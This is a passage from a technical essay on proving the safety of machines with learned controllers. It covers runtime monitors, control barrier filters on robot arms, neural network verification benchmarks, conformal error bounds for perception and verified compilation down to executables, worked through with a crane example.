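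−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

This formula is the monitor, and inserting the readings completes the proof for the current run. ModelPlex extracts a program from the part of a proof that it could not finish, whereas Manna and Waldinger extract one from a finished proof. The hard computation happens in advance, so the run-time check is quick.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before the actuators receive it, as in the crane example. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the plant moved as the model predicts. A prediction monitor checks whether the plant could leave the permitted states before the next cycle if it deviates from the model by up to a stated bound. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) identifies the check on the plant as a difference from Simplex, and illustrates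 the need for it with a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and repeating the proof would not make a car safer, because the model would still describe a ball.

A model monitor can detect a false assumption too late to help. The worn brakes in the earlier example slow the crane at only 0.8 m/s². After one period of braking from 2 m/s, the speed is 1.92 m/s instead of the predicted 1.90, and the monitor reports a mismatch. The fallback is to brake, which the crane is already doing, so if it began braking 2.2 m from the stop, it will still hit the stop at about 0.7 m/s. To prevent this, the engineer has to allow for the wear in the envelope. If braking may be as weak as 0.8 m/s², a crane moving at 2 m/s may accelerate only when it is at least 2.83 m from the stop, about half a metre farther than before.

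Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after a deviation only if the deviation is bounded. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose sensors give incomplete measurements of the state.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces a rejected command outright. A filter based on a control barrier function changes it as little as possible. A barrier function h measures the remaining margin, so that h ≥ 0 in the permitted states. The filter requires

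dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is nearly used up, and in continuous time it never drops below zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's request. For many machines this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

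For the crane, h = d − v²/(2B) is the distance left over after braking. Its rate of change is −v − va/B, where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

At d = 2.2 m and v = 2 m/s, the margin h is 0.2 m. With α = 10 per second, the limit is a ≤ 0, so the filter replaces the requested acceleration with constant speed. When the margin is 0.1 m, the crane has to brake at half force, and at zero it has to brake fully. This is smoother than switching straight to the brake.

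The formula assumes that the filter acts at every instant. At d = 2.30 m it permits full acceleration (a = 0.5), but holding that command for 0.1 s leaves the crane too little room to brake. In the next cycle h is negative, and no command satisfies the condition because it requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The engineer must decide in advance what the filter does in that case.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested such a filter on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them apart from one ellipsoid around the hazard, an object the robot must not disturb. It takes about 2 ms on an ordinary laptop processor. In a simulator with six patterns of hazard motion,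 including a stationary hazard, the hazard was moved by more than 1 mm in 27.3% of episodes with the filter and 65.6% without it. The robot completed the task without disturbing the hazard in 50.4% of episodes with the filter and 29.4% without it. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

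This is a large improvement but far from what the theorem would give. Agarwal treats it as an empirical result and lists how the system breaks the theorem's assumptions: it estimates shapes from camera images, holds each command for a whole control step, approximates how the arm's links move and updates the hazard's position only periodically. If no command satisfies the barrier condition, the program carries out the network's original command, so the guard no longer limits the network once the margin is gone. For the crane, this would mean accelerating into the stop.

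Perception errors explain only part of the remaining collisions. In one test condition, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion lowered the collision rate only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so better cameras alone would not restore the guarantee.

### What guarding costs

Separate tests with stationary hazards show what outcomes replaced the prevented collisions. The filter in these tests had the same five ellipsoids and did not track motion.

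| Outcome of an episode | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Object disturbed | 83.4% | 25.2% |
| Object undisturbed, task completed | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Object undisturbed, task not completed | 1.5% | 21.9% |

About two thirds of the reduction in collisions became successes, and one third became harmless failures. These failures happen partly because a filter pushes the robot into positions that were rare or absent in the network's training data, where the network performs worse.

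*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) avoids this by changing only the robot's speed. Its filter, PACS, computes a trajectory along the sequence of movements that the network proposes. At every safety step, it plans a short stretch of this trajectory followed by a full stop on the same path. It then computes everywhere the robot and a nearby person could reach during that time, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on the measurement error. If the plan passes the safety test, the robot carries out the first part; otherwise it performs the stop from the last plan that passed. A tested stop is therefore always available, and safety follows by the same induction as in the guarding theorem.

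They tested PACS on an industrial-style arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reaches for others, taking a block from a moving hand, and bringing a fork to a mouth, which in the measured runs was a hole in a printed face. For sorting, the robot had to be stationary whenever contact was possible. For the other two tasks, contact was allowed if the robot's kinetic energy stayed below an injury threshold. They ran each combination of task and network 30 times, and the average results were as follows.

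| | Without PACS | With PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 79% | 80% |
| Task completed with no violation | 0% | 80% |
| Time in violation of the safety condition | 56% | 0% |

On the sorting task, the robot completed 43% of runs with a barrier-function filter and 80% with PACS. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the barrier filter pushing the robot into unfamiliar positions. Braking suits moving obstacles such as hands, which usually move away, so this comparison favours it.

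The safeguard also lowered the success rate indirectly. PACS requires joint commands, but the networks used in simulation produced gripper movements. Converting these movements into joint commands reduced the average success rate in simulation from 91% to 70%, even with the filter off. Turning the filter on did not change the rate further, so comparing results with the filter off and on would miss this loss.

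### When stopping is not safe

The crane is an easy case because a stationary crane is safe and stays safe. Many processes have no such state. If the robot in the forging cell loses power, its magnets release the blanks. A fallback for that robot has to stop the arms while keeping the magnets on, and somebody has to plan how to put the held blank down. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that stopping midway through an action can create new risks. The article recommends approved exit states for robots whose authorization to act is withdrawn, and testing the robots by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing their behaviour with the approved plan. The same test would suit a fallback controller.

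A chemical reactor that produces heat is harder still, because the material already inside goes on reacting after the feed closes. Suppose the reaction releases 100 kW at 80 °C and twice as much for every further 10 °C, and full cooling removes 300 kW. (These figures are invented and ignore that the material gets used up.) Above about 96 °C, full cooling can no longer hold the temperature, so the permitted states end there even if the vessel can withstand 150 °C. A monitor that waited until the temperature was near the vessel's limit would switch to the fallback too late for it to work.

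The fallback controller in such a plant may have to run for hours, and it needs power, coolant and working pumps throughout. The engineer has to prove that it works from every permitted state, under assumptions that include the availability of all three. This can be as difficult as proving an ordinary controller for the process. Without this proof, the set I has no proved fallback and the guarding theorem does not apply, however good the monitor is.

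### Caution and unchecked harms

A monitor can satisfy the theorem and still make the learned component useless by rejecting nearly everything. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors derived from exact models tend to do this. In the tank's formula, the new level must equal x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a sensor that reads even a fraction of a millilitre too high violates it. The remedy is to add expected sensor error and disturbance to the model and prove it again. This makes the proof harder and may shrink the permitted region.

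Designers may be tempted to relax the monitor instead, as Nesti and colleagues did in their second system, a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as an obstacle gets closer, then stops the rover until an operator acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 ms. But the corridor is only about two metres wide, and large side zones would have caused many needless stops. So they made the side zones smaller, arguing that the network's last layer cannot request more than 1 m/s.

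This argument relies on a property of the network, and the guard was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary. In the simulated cyber-attack, an outsider doubled the network's output to as much as 2 m/s. The rover reached the end of the corridor, and the zones slowed it in several places, but the argument for the side zones no longer applied.

No setting of the monitor can prevent harms that the envelope's variables do not describe. The crane's envelope contains the distance and speed of the crane but not the load hanging from it. If the proved fallback brakes the crane from 2 m/s at 1 m/s² with a load on a 5 m rope, the braking makes the load swing about a metre ahead of the crane. The crane stops 20 cm before the end of the rail, as proved, but the load may hit someone standing beyond the rail. In Agarwal's tests, the elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids, and in 6 of 624 episodes of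 one condition the system guarded the wrong object because another network had misnamed the hazard.

### Guards do not finish the job

A guard restricts what the learned component may do, so it can enforce safety properties but cannot make the plant accomplish anything. For example, a network that always brakes passes every check. The guard can also cause a standstill. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that when something permanently blocks the planned path, braking along that path offers no other way to complete the task. The paper proposes training the network on demonstrations that finish each task by different routes, so that it copes better when a filter overrides it. This makes the network more likely to complete the task but does not prove that it will.

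*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) confirms the problem in experiments comparing three filters on a physical robot whose learned controller could cause spills. All three prevented spills, but two hindered the task, with more stalling. The best filter used a barrier function learned from data, which makes the monitor itself a learned component, but the guarding theorem requires a proved monitor.

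Liveness requires a proved controller that can do the whole job, perhaps slowly. If the load must arrive within 60 seconds, for example, the deadline turns the requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check. Each state now includes a clock, and the permitted states are those from which the proved controller can still deliver the load safely in time. The network may drive while there is time to spare. When the margin runs out, the proved controller takes over and finishes the delivery. The guarantee then covers liveness as well, but only if somebody has written and proved a complete crane controller and nothing blocks the rail.

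### Wrapping or replacing

If the proved controller can do the whole job, the plant may not need the network. The envelope contains most of what such a controller requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) refines control envelopes for self-driving cars into deterministic controllers, which have exactly one action for each situation, and these inherit the safety proof of the envelope. For the crane, one such controller accelerates whenever the envelope permits it, otherwise holds its speed if that is permitted, and otherwise brakes. Every action it takes is one that the envelope allows, so it needs no new safety proof. (Since it never decides to stop at a chosen place, a usable version also needs a rule for that, and a liveness proof.)

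Wrapping a network saves little of this proof effort. The engineer still needs the plant model, the envelope and a proved fallback, and also has to maintain the network, the monitor and the switch. Nesti and colleagues concede that their pendulum does not strictly need a neural network, since conventional formulas balance it well. The network is worth adding only if it improves performance, and a fair test compares the guarded network with the best proved controller, not with the unguarded network. None of the robot experiments above includes that comparison.

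Replacing the learned controller with proved logic is better than guarding it when a few measured quantities describe the task, the physics is well understood and an engineer can write down what good performance means. Cranes, tanks, presses and interlocks usually meet these conditions. In such cases, proved logic is easier to inspect and can come with a liveness proof.

Wrapping makes sense when nobody can write an adequate controller by hand but the danger is still simple to describe. Picking objects from camera images is an example, because the skill is hard to specify but a rule such as "stand still when a hand is within reach" is easy to state. Optimising a large process may be another, if the learned component matches the energy savings of the agents at Fadhili and conventional logic can return the plant to a known operating state. Kabra argues for envelopes on similar grounds, considering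 most industrial controllers too complex to verify directly, whether or not they contain a network.

Some processes allow neither kind of guard, because nobody has a proved fallback or because the possible harm involves quantities that no sensor measures. The learned component can still advise an operator, but a guard's proof would not apply because the plant does not meet its conditions.

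## Proofs about the neural network and what it perceives

A run-time guard, or shield, limits the network's commands without any proof about the network. The alternative is to prove that the network behaves well. Shi and colleagues point out that a guard generally takes fewer resources than verifying the network and doesn't need access to the network's parameters. But a guard depends on a proved fallback controller, which some plants don't have.

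Verifying a trained network N means proving a statement of the form

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of permitted outputs. For the crane, X could contain every state in which it moves at 2 m/s less than 2.30 m from the end stop, and Y every command except acceleration.

### Bounds for a tiny network

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The following network has two such units. It turns a carriage's position error x, between −1 and 1, into motor power y:

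h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the motor must never receive more than 1.5 units of power. The network satisfies this rule because y is the size of x and never exceeds 1.

The simplest way to prove such a property is to propagate intervals through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. The property is true, but the proof fails because the upper bound of 2 is above 1.5. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds each unit separately and ignores their shared dependence on x. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before, so the error can grow quickly.

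Linear bounds preserve the dependence on x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. The bounds are still loose in places. At x = 0, they allow y = 1, although the true value is 0. In a larger network, this slack can again make a proof fail.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound reduces the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. Even plain intervals are now enough to prove the property, because only one unit is active in each case.

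In general, a verifier computes bounds on the network's output over all of X and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds none, it splits the problem and repeats these steps on each part. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a unit is active. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear formula, and a linear solver can settle the case exactly.

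For a ReLU network, the verifier's search always ends in principle, unlike a first-order prover's, but in practice it may take far too long. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the verifier relies on good bounds to rule out most of them in large groups.

### How far verifiers get

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

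The winner's results on six of the 24 benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Planning power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
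| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The method now works well for networks with a few sensor inputs. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and others never finished. Three tools have since settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per property, often in a few seconds.

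The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves little to check in a very large network. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but that benchmark excludes every problem that a simple method could settle. The overall figure of 94% also depends on which problems were selected. Almost a third come from one benchmark with about 4,000 parameters per network, so the figure doesn't predict the chance of success for a new controller.

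The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the benchmark excludes most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

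A verifier's report that a property holds is therefore part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq do for ordinary software.

### From the network to the whole installation

Proving a property of the network alone does not prove a property of the plant. One way to prove something about the plant is to compute, step by step, every state that the network and plant can reach together. Each step adds approximation error, which accumulates. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), such guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. For a controller that runs 100 cycles a second, that is a few seconds.

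Daggitt and colleagues split the proof in two. A verifier proves a property ψ of the actual network, and an interactive theorem prover shows that the whole system's safety property Φ holds with any controller that satisfies ψ. The second proof can use induction, so it can cover unlimited time. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write ψ once and translates it for both tools.

Their first example is a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor misreports the car's position by at most 0.25. The car moves by its sideways speed plus the wind. The network then receives the new reading s′ and the previous one s, and its output is added to the speed. The property ψ is

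if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

In other words, the network must stay within 1.25 of the formula s − 2s′. Let r be the difference between them, e and e′ the sensor errors in the two readings, and δ the next change in the wind. When the formula replaces N in the equations of motion, the old position, speed and wind cancel, and the car's next position is

e − 2e′ + r + δ.

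Its distance from the middle of the road is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again, and the argument repeats forever. (The car has to start in the middle of the road, at rest and without wind.)

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Each prover assumes ψ without checking it, so the proof depends on the verifier, Marabou, being right about ψ and on Vehicle translating it correctly. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so it can detect whether someone has replaced the network since verification.

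The example also supports replacing a network with a formula where the physics is simple. The proof shows that the network is close enough to the formula s − 2s′. A controller that computes this formula exactly would do the job better, because it has r = 0 and keeps the car within 1.75 units of the middle.

### A drug-dosing controller

The second example has a continuous plant model. A network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its five inputs are the drug's current blood concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case in more detail.

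The plant model treats the body as a single volume of blood. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then fades exponentially. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. With the constants printed for one example patient, it is about 0.0415 times the dose, and the limit is 30 units. If c is the current concentration, ψ therefore amounts to

c + 0.0415 × dose ≤ 30.

At c = 20, the network may give a dose of up to about 240 units. Marabou can check this limit because it is a linear inequality. Rocq handles the calculus and the induction. As long as each dose peaks before the next one is given, the drug left from earlier doses only declines after that. The concentration when a new dose is given, plus that dose's peak, is therefore an upper bound on the concentration until the next decision.

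The theorem covers any number of doses, which reachability tools could not have done, but its assumptions are strong. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments. As printed, the formula for the total concentration also leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start of treatment, though adding that term would probably not be hard. In addition, ψ does not require the treatment to work.

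### Neural certificates

In both examples a person had to find ψ and the inductive argument. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a neural network can learn part of the argument instead. A proof rule sets conditions on a function of the plant's state, such as the barrier conditions that v²/(2B) − d meets for the crane. The network learns a function that meets these conditions at sampled states. A solver then uses the full plant model to check them at every state. If the check fails, the counterexample can go into the next round of training.

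The learned function is called a neural certificate. Daggitt and colleagues object that such certificates put an unverified network at the centre of the safety argument. This is a fair criticism of a certificate straight from training, but it doesn't apply once a solver has checked the certificate, as Abate requires. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also treats this check as essential, but points out that a ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, so the usual condition on the rate of change doesn't apply there.

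The check also limits the size of the certificate. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods need complete knowledge of the plant and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. The two sets of certificates in the 2026 competition were small:

| Case | Network | Plant model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a cross-wind | 2 inputs, 1 output | Discrete steps | Never leaves the road |
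| Drug dosing | 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 | One volume of blood, continuous time | Doses never exceed the limit |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 parameters, 2–6 inputs | Part of the verified network | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Stability of a quadcopter | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | A small network trained to imitate the quadcopter | 68 proved, 12 refuted |

In the quadcopter case, the plant model is also learned, so the proofs hold for that model. Someone still has to show how closely it matches the equations of flight.

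### No formula for a hand

All these properties concern measured quantities such as distances and concentrations. An engineer can also write "the arm is clear of the press" as an inequality between coordinates, but cannot do the same for "this image shows a hand". A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers, and nobody can define which lists show a hand, whether bare, gloved or half hidden behind a blank. When verifying a hand detector, an engineer can therefore state the permitted output Y easily but cannot specify the input set X.

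Verification benchmarks usually replace X with something that can be defined. The task is to determine whether small changes to any of the pixels in one labelled image can change the network's answer. Even this is difficult. Ladner and colleagues include a classifier for small photographs that is right on 57% of test images. When each pixel may change by 8 steps out of 255, the proof succeeds for only 35% of them. Such a proof covers faint noise on a known photograph, so it doesn't extend to a new photograph of a different hand.

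Another benchmark, MetaRoom, moves the camera instead of changing the pixels independently. The winner settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more promising substitute is a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and it produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the given distance for every input in a small range, which is the kind of error bound that a control proof needs. The winner proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. However, X contains only the images that the generator can produce, so if the generator cannot produce images of fog, the proof does not cover fog.

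### An error bound for the crane

Since no one can define the images, the proof about the plant has to assume a bound on the perception error. For example, the theorem about the car in the cross-wind assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

Suppose a camera and a network estimate the crane's distance from the end stop. The crane is moving at 2 m/s, and the estimate is 2.40 m. The envelope requires at least 2.30375 m for acceleration, so the check passes, but the true distance is 2.15 m. After accelerating for 0.1 s, the crane is moving at 2.05 m/s with 1.9475 m left, and it needs about 2.101 m to stop. It is about 0.15 m short, so it hits the end stop at roughly 0.55 m/s. The proof of the envelope is still valid, but it applies to the true distance, and the check used the estimate.

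If the estimate is never more than 0.25 m too long, subtracting 0.25 m from it restores the guarantee. The check then uses 2.15 m and rejects the acceleration, so the crane brakes and comes to rest 15 cm before the stop. In general, if the error is at most e, the true distance is at least the estimate minus e, so any command that passes the check with that smaller distance is safe.

The correction reduces performance somewhat. When the estimate is 0.25 m too short, a crane moving at 2 m/s may accelerate only if it is really at least 2.80 m from the stop, half a metre more than necessary. If the error exceeds 0.25 m, the guarantee no longer holds.

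A yes-or-no detector is harder to correct because the engineer can't subtract an error margin from an answer like "no hand". The engineer can make the detector report a hand whenever its confidence is low, but this stops the press more often and doesn't catch errors the network makes with high confidence.

### Where the bound comes from

An engineer can estimate the bound from data with conformal prediction. For example, the engineer collects 999 camera images, measures the true distance for each with a surveying laser, and sorts the network's 999 errors by size. The 990th smallest becomes the bound e. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability that it is at most e is at least 99%. For n images and a permitted failure rate α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

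The conformal argument makes no assumption about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. For this reason, two of the competition tools, NNV and its successor n2v, include conformal methods, though these methods give only probabilistic guarantees.

A 99% guarantee per image is weak for a controller. The crane takes ten readings a second, so the bound would fail for about 360 of the 36,000 readings in an hour. Many of these failures would be harmless, because the crane would be far from the stop or the estimate would be too short. But a failure rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 measured images. Images from one video also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images. It is better to treat each complete run of the crane as one example and use its largest error. With 999 independent runs, the bound then holds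 throughout the next run with a probability of at least 99%.

The probability is also an average. If one image in ten comes from the night shift, a 99% bound could hold for 99.9% of daytime images and only 91% of those taken at night.

This argument no longer holds when conditions change, because new images then come from a different source than the old ones. Suppose 5% of images now show fog, which none of the original 999 did. The overall failure rate could rise from 1% to almost 6%, and there is no guarantee for the foggy images. Samari and colleagues describe getting from recorded data to unseen behaviour as a central challenge for any guarantee based on data.

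The controller itself can cause the shift. If operators drove the crane slowly while the engineer collected the images, a network that drives it faster will produce more motion blur. The engineer can recalibrate with new images, but only after somebody notices the change and measures the true distances again.

### Sensors that need no recognition

For many industrial hazards, a dedicated sensor avoids the problem. A light curtain, for example, is a row of parallel light beams in front of a machine. When something interrupts a beam, the machine stops. The curtain reacts to any object wider than the gap between its beams, so it doesn't have to recognise a hand. An interrupted beam is a simple physical condition that a manufacturer can test and certify the device to detect.

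If a hand moves at no more than 2 m/s, and the light curtain and press together take 0.15 s to stop the stroke, the curtain must stand at least 30 cm from the press, plus an allowance for how far a finger can reach between the beams before one of them reacts. A proof can use this bound just as it can use the crane's braking distance, and the bound doesn't depend on the colour of a glove or on a network's training data.

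A light curtain protects people only if nobody reaches around or over it and the press can stop in mid-stroke. It can't tell a hand from a metal blank, so a cell that feeds blanks through the same opening needs another way to let them pass. A camera with a neural network can tell them apart, which is why manufacturers want one where people and robots share a space.

If a certified sensor can measure the dangerous quantity directly, the safety proof should rely on that sensor instead of the camera. For the crane, a laser rangefinder with an error of at most 5 mm would shrink the safety margin from 25 cm to 5 mm. The network could still use the camera to find the load, where a mistake would delay the delivery but not send the crane into the end stop.

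## From the proved program to the running machine

Suppose an engineer has proved the crane's control envelope and fitted an accurate rangefinder. The envelope is a formula about real numbers, but the crane moves because a processor switches current to a motor and a brake. Whether the crane stays within the envelope depends on fixed-size numbers, a compiler, a processor with deadlines, drivers for the sensors and actuators, and machinery that wears out. Each of these belongs to the trusted base until somebody proves that it does what the layer above assumes.

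### Real numbers in 32 bits

Rounding is usually a small problem. Near 2.3, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so a few rounded operations change the crane's limit of 2.30375 m by roughly a thousandth of a millimetre.

Overflow can be much worse. Suppose the program stores speeds as whole numbers of micrometres per second. A speed of 2 m/s is then 2,000,000, and its square is 4 trillion, but the largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.1 billion. Processors commonly keep only the lowest 32 bits of the product, which here leaves 1,385,447,424. The program would then compute a braking distance of 0.7 mm instead of 2 m, and let the crane accelerate with about 30 cm left.

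The code generator in Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) turns safety checks of this kind into C programs. One of its inputs is a check that ModelPlex derived for a ground robot. If the obstacle ahead of the robot is stationary, this check is the same as the crane's condition for accelerating, except that it uses ">" instead of "≥".

SPIRAL rewrites the formula in small steps, each replacing an expression with an equal one that is closer to code. For instance, a sum of products starts as two passes over the data, one to multiply and one to add, and a later rule merges them into a single loop. Because every step preserves equality, the final program would compute the original formula exactly on a machine that could calculate with real numbers.

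Computers can't do exact arithmetic on all real numbers, so SPIRAL computes with intervals. It stores each number as a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards after every operation, which keeps the true value between them. A comparison can then return "yes", "no" or "unknown". If the distance is between 2.3037 and 2.3039 m and the limit is between 2.3036 and 2.3038 m, the intervals overlap, so the program can't determine whether the distance exceeds the limit. A safe program treats this "unknown" as a "no" and brakes.

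The robot's check takes about 100 cycles on a desktop processor, or less than 30 nanoseconds, so this caution adds little delay. But the argument depends on every rewriting rule being correct and correctly programmed. The team had begun to formalise the rules in the proof checker Rocq (then called Coq), but had not finished by the end of the project.

### From source code to machine code

The C program still has to be compiled, and even a correct compiler can remove a safety check. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and compilers may assume that programs never perform them. In Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted programs, a routine clean-up left code that shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, so the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing.

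A verified compiler comes with a theorem that the machine code does only what the source program may do, as long as the source program avoids undefined operations. A safety property that holds for every run of the source then also holds for the executable. Two well-known examples are CompCert, for C, and CakeML, for a dialect of the language ML. Their theorems cover what a program computes but not how long it takes.

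The theorem replaces trust in the compiler's code with trust in two formal models, one of the source language and one of the processor's instructions. Regehr, who helped develop the compiler-testing tool Csmith, suggests gaining confidence in CompCert either by examining details, such as whether its models of C and x86 processors are right, or by other means, such as testing it against other compilers.

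### A chain of proofs down to the executable

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, joined these layers into one chain. They object that SPIRAL's verification doesn't cross the gaps between layers, such as the step to interval arithmetic or the compiler. VeriPhy starts from a hybrid program that an engineer has proved safe and ends with an executable for ARM or x64 processors:

1. ModelPlex derives the monitors, and KeYmaera X proves that a "sandbox", which combines them with a fallback controller, is safe.
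2. A separate checker, which the team verified in Isabelle, confirms the KeYmaera X proof. These proofs have around 200,000 steps, and checking the one for a small robot took 6.5 seconds.
3. Another proof in Isabelle shows that a formula that comes out true in 32-bit interval arithmetic is true of the real numbers. An overflow produces infinity instead of a wrong number, so the crane in the example above would brake.
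4. CakeML compiles the sandbox, and its correctness theorem carries the result down to machine code.

The final theorem applies to the executable. It guarantees that the plant is in a safe state unless the program runs out of memory or reports that the plant's behavior does not match the model.

VeriPhy's trusted base consists of the cores of two provers (about 12,000 lines), some definitions that people translated by hand from one prover to another, a small parser, the solver for real-number arithmetic, the isolation that stops an untrusted controller from overwriting the sandbox's memory, and six functions that connect the sandbox to the outside world. The user writes these functions, which do things such as read sensors and set motor speeds. About 150 lines of logic specify what the functions must do, but VeriPhy does not verify them.

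A sensor driver that kept returning an old reading would therefore break the guarantee. In the robot example, the model monitor would not detect this, because it checks only that enough distance remains and that the cycle is not late.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle from 75 cm away. When a deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle, the sandbox took over about 4.6 cm away and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The theorem assumes correct sensor readings, but the robot's rangefinder typically detects only about 94% of obstacles. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* later makes the method more robust and extends it to more kinds of model.

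### Where testers found the bugs

The tool Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Over three years, Csmith's developers reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes testing the CompCert compiler for about six years of processor time. The tests found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The tests also found a handful of crashes. They found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, although every other compiler tested had bugs in its optimisation passes.

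A compiler may still have bugs when Csmith stops finding them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that other techniques still found many in GCC and LLVM after Csmith no longer did, because Csmith's random programs never exercised some parts of those compilers. For CompCert, though, Csmith's failure to find bugs is much better evidence, because it agrees with a proof.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

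| Location of the fault | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server took the first part of a request for the whole and crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a crash of the prover and reported incorrect programs as verified |
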